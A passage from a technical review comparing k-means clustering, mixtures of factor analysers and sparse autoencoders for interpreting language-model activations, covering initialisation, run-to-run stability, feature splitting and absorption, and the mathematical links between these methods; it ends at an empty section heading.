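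Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected error of such a start is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the lowest possible error, even before Lloyd's algorithm improves it. This bound rules out the arbitrarily large error ratios of the rectangle example, but it is weak when K is large. For K = 32,000, the factor is about 99, whereas a single centroid at the overall mean has an error only 3.3 times the lowest if the best clustering explains 70% of the variance.

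Researchers also restart the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest error. With five random starts on the rectangle, the chance that all five fail is 0.4%.

### When K is in the thousands

Restarts help much less when there are many clusters. Suppose the activations form 1,000 equally common groups with wide gaps between them, and a researcher starts Lloyd's algorithm from 1,000 random activations. On average, 368 groups get no starting centroid, while others get two or more. The algorithm rarely fixes this, because a spare centroid would have to cross a gap to reach a missed group. The number of missed groups has a standard deviation of only about 10 across runs, so the best of ten restarts still misses about 353. The ten runs also have nearly the same error even though they miss different groups, so similar errors don't show that the runs found similar clusters.

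K-means++ would avoid most of these misses if the groups were compact, but it works less well in high dimensions. In the silhouette example, two groups in 2,304 dimensions had centres 9.6 apart. Squared distances are typically 4,608 within a group and 4,700 between groups, so the second centroid comes from the other group only 50.5% of the time. Outliers also distort the choice, since an activation 30 times as far from the mean as the rest is about 450 times as likely as a typical one to become the second centroid.

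K-means++ has to choose its centroids one after another. For 4 million activations and 32,000 clusters, it calculates 128 billion distances, as many as one assignment step of Lloyd's algorithm. Every restart repeats this seeding and then runs Lloyd's algorithm again.

### Comparing two runs

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 12 in one run may correspond to cluster 700 in another. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by looking at pairs of activations. Of N pairs, let P<sub>1</sub> be the number that share a cluster in the first run, P<sub>2</sub> the number that share one in the second, and S the number that share one in both. For two unrelated clusterings with the same cluster sizes, S would average P<sub>1</sub>P<sub>2</sub>/N. The index is

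(S − P<sub>1</sub>P<sub>2</sub>/N) / ((P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub>)/2 − P<sub>1</sub>P<sub>2</sub>/N)

In the five-point example of Lloyd's algorithm, the clusters were {A, B} and {C, D, E} after the first iteration, and {A, B, C} and {D, E} at the end. Each grouping puts 4 of the 10 pairs of points together, and two of these pairs (A with B, and D with E) are together in both groupings. The index is (2 − 1.6)/(4 − 1.6) = 0.17, although only C changed clusters.

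Without the correction for chance, any two clusterings with a large K would look alike, because both put almost every pair of points in different clusters. Two unrelated groupings into 1,000 equal clusters agree on 99.8% of pairs. The index also falls when two runs differ only in resolution. If the second run cuts each of the first run's 1,000 clusters in half, the index is 0.67, even though every original boundary remains.

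Researchers can instead compare centroids by pairing each centroid in one run with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one. If each centroid were matched to its nearest neighbour, several could match the same one, and clusters that had disappeared might go unnoticed.

The adjusted Rand index and centroid matching can give different results for rare states. A cluster with 1% of the activations contains only 0.01% of all pairs of activations, so it can disappear between runs with almost no effect on the adjusted Rand index. Centroid matching gives it the same weight as any other cluster.

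### Stable results can be wrong

K-means with K = 2 cuts both long streaks from the earlier example in half, grouping the left halves together and the right halves together. That split has the lowest error, so repeated runs will return the same wrong clusters, even on fresh samples from the same streaks.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that, with enough data, stability depends on whether the objective has a single best solution, not on whether the number of clusters, K, is right. Suppose three equally large, compact groups lie on a line at 0, 10 and 20. With K = 2, merging the middle group with either neighbour gives the same error, so the result changes from sample to sample. If the third group moves to 21, merging the first two becomes the only best solution, so the result is stable even though it merges two real groups.

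Their theory assumes an algorithm that always finds the lowest error. With thousands of clusters, runs can settle on different local optima, which adds instability even when a single best solution exists. Comparing runs is therefore useful mainly for casting doubt on clusters that don't come back, since those that do still need other evidence.

### Three starts for a mixture of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues tested three ways of placing the initial centroids of their mixture of factor analysers, keeping all other settings the same. They trained each model until the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps, then measured the distances between its learned centroids.

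| Starting centroids | Training steps | Average distance between final centroids | Standard deviation of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 | 65.4 |
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.8 | 106.2 |
| Random vectors | 38,880 | 71.9 | 10.3 |

Starting from random vectors took 39% more training steps than starting from k-means and often ended in a poor fit, with centroids at nearly uniform distances from one another. Starting from random activations was quickest, but the mixture fitted the data less well than the one that started from k-means. Its centroids were also the furthest apart, so a wide spread is not a sign of a good fit. The step counts leave out the time k-means takes, and Shafran and colleagues note that choosing random activations is easier on very large datasets.

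This test shows which kind of starting point works best, but not whether repeated runs find the same components. Checking this would require doing several runs from each kind of starting point and comparing the components found.

### Reordering the data in exemplar partitioning

Exemplar partitioning has no starting centroids, but its regions depend on the order in which activations arrive. Rumbelow measured this effect at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by building five dictionaries at each of three resolutions. The five at each resolution differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data. Rumbelow matched the regions' mean directions one-to-one across dictionaries and defined a region's stability as its average cosine similarity with its partners in the other four.

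Rumbelow also looked for a way to predict stability from a single dictionary. The proposed statistic is

D = log<sub>10</sub>(m c²)

Here m is the number of activations in the region. The coherence c is the length of the average of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. The reasoning is that a mean is more reliable when it averages many activations that agree. A region with 1,000 activations and coherence 0.7 has D = 2.7, while one with 5 activations and coherence 0.95 has D = 0.65.

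The table gives the rank correlation between each quantity and the regions' stability. A correlation of 1 means that both put the regions in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Percentile | Average number of regions | Rank correlation: D | Members alone | Coherence alone | Stability, lowest fifth by D | Stability, highest fifth by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,934 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
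| 4 | 1,237 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 303 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The correlation for D is about 0.68 at every resolution, and matched cosines average about 0.81 in the top fifth of regions and 0.60 in the bottom fifth. Most of the correlation comes from the number of members, since coherence improves it only slightly. The closeness of an exemplar to its region's mean had a weak negative correlation with the region's stability.

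Rumbelow suggests setting aside regions with low D before interpreting the rest. This takes little compute because it needs only one dictionary, but it would also remove many rare states, since regions with few members usually score low.

Even in the top fifth, a cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees between matched means. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because once a build has processed an activation, one of its exemplars must lie within the threshold distance of it. Two builds on activations that form no groups would therefore also match to some extent. Without measuring how closely such builds match, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.81 reflects real structure.

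### How many dictionary features recur

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem, because training starts from random weights and can end in different local optima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

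An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. For two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, 30% of features were shared.

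Some of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of the feature predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters embedded in longer words. Overlap between the SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and higher L0, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

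Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different networks, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match.

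Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares four types of SAE at similar L0. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Hierarchical TopK SAEs use one dictionary trained to work at several values of that number, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a cut-off for each feature.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
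|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on coefficient size | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The standard SAE was the most repeatable and the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more dependent on the seed, but Song and colleagues found it more consistent in the settings they chose, so the question is unsettled. Extra training doesn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

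As in exemplar partitioning, rarer items were less repeatable. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

### What returns when individual features do not

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they span similar subspaces in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, of which 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions span the same plane.

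The factor directions of an MFA are ambiguous in the same way, and so are the boundaries between clusters that divide a smooth circle. A low match between individual clusters then shows that the boundaries are arbitrary, but the circle itself may still be real.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the control that Rumbelow's test lacks, training SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically generated explanations of those features could still score well, so measuring repeatability revealed a failure that interpretability scores would not have revealed.

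### Attempts at steadier dictionaries

One remedy is to combine several SAEs into one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most repeatable features and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

Other methods change the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces it with a search for the best few coefficients for each activation, and reports more consistent dictionaries on both vision and language models. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, and reports better agreement across seeds for standard and TopK SAEs.

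A third proposal, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of k-means centroids, with a small correction. In tests on the image network DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and the variance explained was almost the same.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability comes from the starting point. Every run used the same centroids as its initial dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs and measured the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical dictionaries.

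| Pair of SAEs | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, same centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, same centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When both runs started from the same centroids, an ordinary TopK SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, two archetypal SAEs with different random starts were 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while two ordinary ones were 0.17 apart. The experiments cover only one layer of one small language model and one class of images, but they are strong evidence that the archetypal SAE's reported stability came mostly from the shared start.

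The same mistake is easy to make with clusters. Two mixtures that start from the same k-means centroids may agree at the end because they never moved far apart. A convincing test starts each run from different centroids and checks whether the results become more alike during training. Brzozowski and Chung also recommend centring. The k-means centroids they computed for Pythia-160M had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.36 before centring and almost 0 afterwards, so uncentred comparisons make unrelated runs look similar.

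### Clusters and features on the same test

None of the studies discussed here runs the same stability test on clusters and SAE features. Fel and colleagues came closest by testing two forms of matrix factorisation, an older family of methods that also describes activations as sums. Both had matched cosines of about 0.93, but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance, compared with 90% for the TopK SAE. K-means is even more constrained, so it might also be more stable than an SAE, but they didn't include it in the stability comparison.

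The average matched cosine of 0.70 to 0.73 for Rumbelow's regions is not comparable with the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues report for TopK SAEs. Rumbelow reordered the data for a language model while keeping the centre and the distance threshold fixed, whereas Fel and colleagues changed the initial weights of SAEs for an image network. A fair comparison would use the same activations, equal numbers of clusters and features, independent starts and one matching rule, with an untrained network as a control. It should also compare how the runs describe individual activations, because two clusterings with similar centroids can still assign many activations near their boundaries differently.

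## How clustering and sparse dictionaries are related mathematically

K-means and sparse dictionary learning solve versions of the same problem. Both approximate each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned list, with the aim of keeping the squared error low. K-means uses only one vector per activation, with a weight of 1, while a sparse dictionary can use several, each with its own weight.

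### The dictionary objective and the SAE

Suppose a dictionary has M directions, v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>M</sub>, each of length 1, and an activation x has coefficients z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>M</sub>, none of them negative. Sparse dictionary learning looks for the directions and coefficients that minimise

‖x − (z<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>M</sub>v<sub>M</sub>)‖² + λ(z<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>M</sub>)

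added up over all activations. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large coefficients, and a higher λ pushes more of them to zero. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every coefficient would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and limit L0 directly.

Even with the directions fixed, finding the best coefficients for one activation takes a search. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, which calculates one number for each feature:

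u<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub> · x + b<sub>j</sub>

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the feature's encoder direction and b<sub>j</sub> is a bias. A nonlinear step turns these numbers into coefficients, and the decoder adds up the scaled directions and a constant vector a:

x̂ = a + z<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>M</sub>v<sub>M</sub>

The main types of SAE differ in the nonlinear step.

| Type of SAE | Coefficient z<sub>j</sub> |
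|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard SAE) | u<sub>j</sub> if it is positive, otherwise 0 |
| JumpReLU | u<sub>j</sub> if it exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0 |
| TopK | u<sub>j</sub> if it is among a fixed number of the largest, otherwise 0 |

ReLU and TopK give different results with the earlier dictionary, whose directions are right, left, up and down. If the encoder directions equal the dictionary directions and the biases are zero, the encoder computes 3, −3, 1 and −1 for the activation (3, 1). ReLU keeps the 3 for right and the 1 for up, which reconstructs the activation exactly. TopK with one active feature keeps only the 3 for right, so it reconstructs (3, 0).

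A penalty of λ = 1 changes the best coefficients from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, because (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5 and (1 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 0.5. A ReLU SAE can produce these values with biases of −0.5. The penalty shrinks the remaining coefficients as well as setting others to zero. TopK needs no penalty, so it avoids this shrinkage.

### K-means as a dictionary

The dictionary problem becomes k-means if the vectors can have any length and each activation has exactly one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. The sum then reduces to a single vector, and the total squared error is the k-means error E. The vectors that minimise it are the centroids.

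*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) groups k-means with PCA, SAEs and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which only adds non-negative parts. All four methods approximate the table of activations by multiplying a table of coefficients by a table of vectors.

| Method | Restriction on the coefficients | Restriction on the vectors |
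|---|---|---|
| K-means | One per activation, equal to 1 | None |
| PCA | None | Perpendicular, of length 1 |
| NMF | None negative | No negative entries |
| SAE | Few nonzero, calculated by an encoder | Usually of length 1 |

Fel, Boutin and colleagues see the main weakness of k-means as its use of only one vector per activation, which prevents it from describing a combination of concepts. Its advantage is that every reconstruction is a centroid, which lies close to real activations. In their tests on three image networks, k-means reconstructions were closer to real activations than those of PCA, though the difference was large for only one network. Rumbelow is more cautious about using means, because the network may never produce the mean of a group.

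Fel, Boutin and colleagues also compared the vectors that each method found on different subsets of the images. K-means had the lowest mismatch (0.04 to 0.08), followed by NMF (0.14 to 0.17) and PCA (0.38 to 0.43). This test may make k-means look more consistent than it is, because the researchers ran the methods on one class of image at a time. Centroids from one class probably share a large offset, which would make them look alike even if the clusters differed. The test did not include an SAE.

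### An encoder that finds the nearest centroid

An SAE encoder can carry out the assignment step of k-means exactly. The squared distance from x to a centroid c is ‖x‖² − 2c · x + ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value of

c · x − ‖c‖²/2

The centroid c nearest to an activation x is the one that maximizes c·x − ‖c‖²/2. This expression has the same form as the encoder's formula, with c as the encoder direction and −‖c‖²/2 as the bias. With these weights, a TopK encoder with one active feature selects the nearest centroid.

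The encoder needs the biases to pick the right centroid. In the five-point example of Lloyd's algorithm, the final centroids were (0.67, 1) and (8, 1), and C was at (2, 1). Without the biases, the two features score 2.3 and 17 for C, so the encoder picks the wrong centroid because that centroid is a longer vector. Adding the biases changes the scores to 1.6 and −15.5, and the encoder picks the right one. Reproducing k-means fully then requires replacing the selected feature's score with 1.

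*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that a TopK SAE divides activation space into cells with flat walls, one for each possible set of active features. With one active feature, the cells are like Voronoi cells, except that a wall need not lie halfway between two centres. With two active features out of 16,384, there are about 134 million possible sets, so an SAE can divide the space into far more cells than k-means can with the same number of vectors.

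### Letting the coefficient vary

If the single coefficient can take any non-negative value, each dictionary element covers a ray from the origin instead of a point. For a direction v of length 1, the best coefficient is x · v, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (x · v)². The best direction therefore has the largest x · v, and so the smallest angle to x. A TopK SAE with one active feature can select this direction exactly if each encoder direction equals its dictionary direction and the biases are zero.

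A sparse dictionary that uses only one direction per activation, with a free coefficient, is close to k-means but not the same. For example, (3, 1) and (9, 3) lie on one ray from the origin, so a single dictionary direction reconstructs both perfectly with different coefficients, while k-means needs two centroids. The gain is much smaller for a compact group far from the origin. If the group is round and has 2,304 dimensions, a free coefficient removes the error along one dimension and leaves the error along the other 2,303 unchanged.

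Rumbelow uses exemplar partitioning with both fixed and free coefficients. When a classifier predicts something about a text, the coefficient of the nearest region is fixed at 1, so the classifier's only input is how often the text's tokens fall in each region. The coefficient is free when the task is to reconstruct activations.

### K-SVD

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced K-SVD in 2006 as a generalisation of k-means. It learns a dictionary by alternating between two steps, as Lloyd's algorithm does:

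1. Keep the directions fixed and search for a few good coefficients for each activation.
2. Update the directions one at a time. For each direction, take the activations that use it, subtract what all the other directions contribute to them, and find the single direction and set of coefficients that best fit what remains.

The second step of K-SVD uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the single direction and the per-row coefficients that best approximate a table. If each activation uses only one element, with its coefficient fixed at 1, the best update for an element is the mean of the activations that use it, and K-SVD becomes Lloyd's algorithm.

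When each activation uses one dictionary element with a free coefficient, K-SVD resembles spherical k-means but updates the directions differently. Suppose the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) are assigned to the same direction. Spherical k-means first scales both to length 1, so their average points at 45 degrees. K-SVD gives the horizontal direction, because the longer activation contributes more to the error. The total squared error is 1 for the horizontal direction and 2.5 for the diagonal one.

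K-SVD searches for the coefficients of every activation in every round, which is slow for hundreds of millions of activations and thousands of directions. An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients with only one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step, but they may be worse than those a search would find for the same dictionary.

### Shared directions and local directions

Within a region of activation space where the same features are active, an SAE's reconstruction is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. Budd and colleagues therefore describe SAEs as a generalisation of k-means, whose reconstruction is constant within each region. They find that if every region could have its own linear function, the most accurate method of this kind would use a centroid plus PCA within each region, keeping each principal component whose local variance exceeds the penalty for using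 it.

They tested this on 100 points in two dimensions, drawn from three clusters. TopK SAEs consistently had lower squared error than k-means, but higher than k-means with one local principal component added to each cluster. This agrees with the theory, though in two dimensions a centroid and one local direction leave little error.

SAEs lose accuracy because all their cells share one list of directions, but this also gives each coefficient the same meaning in every cell. Local PCA fits separate directions in each cell, so the first coefficient in one cell is unrelated to the first coefficient in another.

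The mixture of factor analysers is close to the local version. Shafran and colleagues write it as one large dictionary of all the centroids and factor directions. A centroid's coefficient is the responsibility of its component, and a factor direction's coefficient is that responsibility multiplied by the activation's local coordinate. With 32,000 components and ten factor directions each, the dictionary has 352,000 vectors. Usually one responsibility is close to 1, so almost all of the reconstruction comes from 11 of these vectors.

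These 11 vectors are always used together, so the mixture allows 32,000 different sets. An ordinary dictionary of the same size with 11 active features would allow about 10<sup>53</sup>.

### 200 clusters or 19 directions

The main argument for dictionaries is that they can describe many combinations with few directions. Suppose a word's activation depends on which of ten colours it names, which of five languages it is in and which of four grammatical roles it has. Clustering needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 clusters to describe every combination, while a dictionary needs only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 directions, with three active at a time. A dictionary can also describe a combination missing from the training data, such as an Italian adjective meaning "blue", for which k-means has no centroid.

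Rumbelow uses a similar example to explain the order in which clusters split. Two activations are close when they share their most heavily weighted features. Coarse regions therefore group words by the heaviest feature, and finer regions divide those groups by progressively lighter features.

We can check this by giving the colour directions a weight of 10, the language directions 4 and the role directions 2, with all the directions perpendicular. The squared distance between two words is then 200 if they differ only in colour, 32 if they differ only in language and 8 if they differ only in role. The table shows what a method with a distance threshold, such as exemplar partitioning, would find if all combinations were equally common.

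| Threshold on squared distance | Regions | What the members of a region share | Variance explained by the regions' means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 40 and 200 | 10 | Colour | 85% |
| Between 8 and 32 | 50 | Colour and language | 97% |
| Below 8 | 200 | Colour, language and role | 100% |

No threshold gives one region for each of the five languages. K-means with K = 5 would not find the languages either, because separating them explains only 12% of the variance, while merging the ten colours into any five groups explains 38%. A feature that is always weaker than the features it occurs with appears only as a subdivision of other groups. French, for example, would be split across at least ten regions, one for each colour.

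A researcher can still recover a direction for red from the centroids by averaging the 20 centroids of red words and subtracting the overall mean. But this requires knowing which 20 to average, and the dictionary was supposed to provide that grouping. Rumbelow suggests labelling a region by its differences from neighbouring regions, but leaves this for future work.

A mixture of factor analysers falls between clustering and a sparse dictionary. Within one colour, the 20 combinations of language and role vary in only seven dimensions, so ten components, each with a centre and seven local directions, can describe all 200 combinations. That takes 80 vectors, compared with 200 for clustering and 19 for a sparse dictionary. The mixture stores the distinction between French and English ten times, once per colour, and has nothing linking the copies.

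The argument depends on how many combinations occur. If the data contained only 15 of the 200, then 15 clusters would describe them with fewer vectors than the dictionary. The argument also depends on the network representing each combination as the sum of its properties. If the network represents a red noun differently from the sum of "red" and "noun", a dictionary needs extra directions for the difference.

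### A background colour without its own region

Rumbelow's experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red" illustrates the argument in a real model. The colour in brackets never got its own regions.

A second, clearer version of the experiment used 200 prompts in which yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse setting gave two regions, one for red and one for blue. The finer setting gave four: red after blue, red after yellow, blue after red and blue after yellow. Yellow divided both coarse regions, so the model's activations clearly depended on whether yellow was present, but no region stood for yellow itself.

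The background colour can still be recovered from the distances to all the regions, though not from the nearest region alone. With the three coarse regions of the first version, the nearest region was always that of the final colour, followed by that of the colour in brackets and then that of the absent colour. However, the distances do not split the activation into a red part and a blue part.

The final colour was likely to dominate because the activations came from the final token, which was the colour word itself. The colour in brackets could affect them only through context. The experiment also did not include an SAE, so it shows a limit of regions but not that an SAE would have found a feature for the background colour.

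### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE does not always find the 19 directions either. In the colour example, several dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Dictionary | Directions | L0 | Sum of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction for each colour, language and role | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| One for each colour and one for each pair of language and role | 30 | 2 | 14.5 |
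| One for each full combination | 200 | 1 | 11.0 |

Combining more properties into each feature reduces the number of active features, and so reduces the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary is large enough, training can therefore produce 30 directions instead of 19, with the single feature for French replaced by four, one for each grammatical role. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. In the extreme case, where only one feature is active per activation, the dictionary contains the same 200 combinations as k-means.

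Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations. A single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three more specific features in a larger dictionary. Splitting can be useful when the finer distinctions are real, but it makes the number of features partly a choice of resolution, like K, the number of clusters.

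David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem in 2024 and named it feature absorption. A general feature is inactive on some of the inputs it seems to describe, because a more specific feature represents the same information instead. For example, a feature may be active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

The penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Using both features gives an L0 of 2 and a sum of coefficients of 2. If the feature for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the word by itself with a coefficient of 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the S feature is now inactive on a word that begins with S. A researcher who uses that feature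 as a detector would miss the word, and couldn't discover the error from the examples on which the feature is active.

### The shapes that each SAE can separate

K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size. SAEs make different assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the part of activation space where each feature can be active.

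Each feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A concept can have a feature of its own only if such a boundary separates it from all other concepts. Suppose three groups lie on one ray from the origin, at distances of 2, 5 and 8. A feature can be active on only the nearest group or only the furthest, but not on only the middle one. K-means with K = 3 separates all three.

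Hindupur and colleagues describe TopK features as separating concepts by angle, because a feature is active only if it is among the largest. This description fits an encoder whose biases are all equal. With unequal biases, TopK can also separate groups by distance, as the encoder for k-means does. In the example of three groups on a ray, the k-means encoder gives the three features scores of 8, 12.5 and 8 for the middle group, so it selects the middle feature. The example does not show whether training would find such a solution.

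To test the assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional Gaussian clusters at different distances from the origin. A straight line could separate the outer clusters but not the inner ones. They used the F1 score to measure how well each feature matched a cluster. The score is 1 if the feature is active on every member of the cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for a separable cluster, but no more than 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK features scored about the same on both clusters, and rather poorly, although the best one matched the separable cluster quite well.

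The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features scored 1 on both clusters. Its encoder measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points (prototypes). It then turns these distances into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, with zeros for all but the closest prototypes. If one prototype is closer than the others by a large enough margin, its coefficient is exactly 1, as in k-means. SpaDE's success therefore partly supports the region picture. The test also suited SpaDE, because each point belonged to only one cluster. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts.

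A second test used five clusters of dimension 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a limit that suited the lowest-dimensional cluster was far too low for the highest. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE could use more features for higher-dimensional clusters. K-means could label the clusters correctly with K = 5, but it would explain none of the variance within them.

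The differences also appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, and its activations formed clusters by part of speech, as in Elman's much smaller network. SpaDE's best features matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU features matched them less well. On DINOv2, an image network, SpaDE's best features also matched the ten classes of photograph most closely. In the two-dimensional test, however, SpaDE divided one true cluster into two, so it can split groups too finely, as k-means does when K is too large.

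### Curved concepts

Some concepts vary continuously, and their activations may lie on a curve or a curved surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples in Llama-3.1-8B. The days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness is the other coordinate. This surface fits in three dimensions, so the ten separate colour directions in the earlier example may not match how a real model represents colour.

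One model describes an activation as a sum of points, each taken from a different shape, which may be curved, with only a few shapes involved at a time. If every shape is a straight ray, the model reduces to the sum of directions behind SAEs. If every shape is a single point and only one is involved, it reduces to the division into regions behind k-means.

A dictionary can represent a curved shape in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small, fixed group of features covers the whole shape. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to one another can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle around the origin, with at most two active at once. In tiling, many features each cover a small part of the shape, such as a short arc of the circle.

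A sparse dictionary behaves much like k-means when its directions tile a shape such as a circle, each covering one part of it. If seven evenly spaced directions cover a circle with one active at a time, each is active on one-seventh of it, and together they explain 93.6% of the variance. K-means with seven centroids divides the circle into the same arcs and explains 93.5%. A feature for "Wednesday" might therefore be one piece of a circle of days, even though it looks like an independent concept when a researcher examines it alone.

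To test when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial activations, which were sums of known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. With very few active features, the SAEs broke the shapes into pieces and shared features between unrelated shapes. With about four active features, compact groups of features captured whole shapes. With many more, the result was what the researchers call dilution, in which redundant features were active at each point and features became less specific. SAEs trained on real language models showed a similar mixture of capture and tiling, which helps to explain why curved structure is hard to see when features are examined one at a time.

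Like Shafran and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for groups of features that belong together. Their method looks for features that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, since features that tile one shape tend not to be active at the same time. Similarity of direction is not enough to identify these groups, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes. In real models, the method found both known shapes and new ones, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that features responding to a mixture of concepts make this kind of grouping unreliable.

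## How much of an activation each method preserves

K-means represents each activation with a single vector, so it should reconstruct activations less accurately than a sparse autoencoder with dozens of active features. The size of this gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much information each method stores per activation.

### Counting the bits

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so a label for one of 16,384 clusters carries 14 bits. An SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 32 has about 2<sup>330</sup> possible sets of active features, so recording which set is active takes about 330 bits. Even if each of the 32 coefficients needed only 16 levels, they would add another 128 bits. K-means would need about 10<sup>99</sup> clusters for its label to carry 330 bits.

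| Description of one activation | Bits to say which vectors | Further numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar partitioning, 203 regions, label only | 7.7 | 0 |
| K-means, 16,384 clusters | 14 | 0 |
| Mixture of factor analysers, 32,000 components | 15 | 10 |
| SAE, 32 of 16,384 features active | 330 | 32 |

These figures are upper limits, because some clusters and some combinations of features are much more common than others.

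A fair comparison also needs the same activations, a similar number of stored vectors and test text that was not used to fit either method. Both methods should treat first tokens the same way, since a few enormous activations there can dominate the squared error. None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions.

### An informal test on Pythia-70M

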